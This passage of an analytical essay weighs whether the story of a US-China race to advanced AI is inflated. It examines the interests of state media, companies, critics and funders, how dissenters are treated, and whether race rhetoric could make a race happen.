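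Chinese state media have an interest in making Chinese AI look strong. Xinhua described DeepSeek's R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had left the United States following China. Americans who quote such articles as evidence of Chinese strength are relying on a source that exaggerates. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu were more sober, noting that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

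Some companies have given up money because of their stated view of China. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up those sales suggests that its concern is sincere, but the ban also kept potential rivals away from its models and probably pleased some officials in Washington. After predicting a race to superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion. Betting on his own forecast suggests that he believes it, but he now also profits if other people do. Neither example shows that the beliefs are correct.

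Critics of the race story have interests and connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer's article is based on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it should not be treated as independent of his work. The article also lists Anthropic among the companies that promoted the story, so Transformer's funding does not seem to have protected Anthropic from criticism.

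### Whether dissenters get a hearing

The debate about Chinese AI is much more open than the one before the Iraq war, when the White House withheld other agencies' doubts. Sceptics have published in Foreign Affairs and testified to Congress, and independent testers can evaluate Chinese models. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Späth's analysis in *The Great AI Game* (2026), produced in cooperation with the Austrian defence ministry, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". Officials may have secret evidence about Xi's plans, but most of the public argument does not depend on it.

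Dissenters face political attacks in Washington. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. These accusations are a poor answer to an argument about safety, because a Chinese official might want the same policy as Sanders for different reasons.

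Sceptics have won some arguments despite such attacks. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Sanders's panel by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In November he announced an understanding with Beijing on military AI.

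### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of an AI race could come true. For that to happen, American talk of a race would have to change American policy, and that policy would have to make China race.

There is good evidence for the first. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while officials and contractors warned about China. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and people then cite these as proof of the race. Their clearest example is the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed because of Washington's controls. DeepSeek did well with it, and that success became an argument for more controls.

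Evidence for the second claim is thinner. Liu and Widder studied what people said and wrote, which cannot show why Beijing spent money or moved chips. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls push a cornered China to look for leverage, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. That forecast is plausible, and China's restrictions on rare earths are a partial example, but China imposed them in response to tariffs, and they are not a race to build AGI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and that person had a reason to blame Washington, but it is relevant because it describes how American words affected an argument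 inside China.

Chinese interest in AI also has explanations other than American rhetoric. Chinese companies saw ChatGPT attract an enormous number of users and would have wanted their own version even if no American had mentioned a race. In 2026, Chinese leaders were probably reacting more to what American models such as Mythos could do than to what Americans said about them. If so, gentler language in Washington would help less than Ó hÉigeartaigh hopes, unless American companies also slowed down.

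Any feedback of this kind would make threat inflation harder to recognise afterwards. If the United States started a national project to build superintelligence and China responded with its own, Altman's 2017 claim would look like foresight, even though it was inflated when he made it and the American project might have helped make it true.
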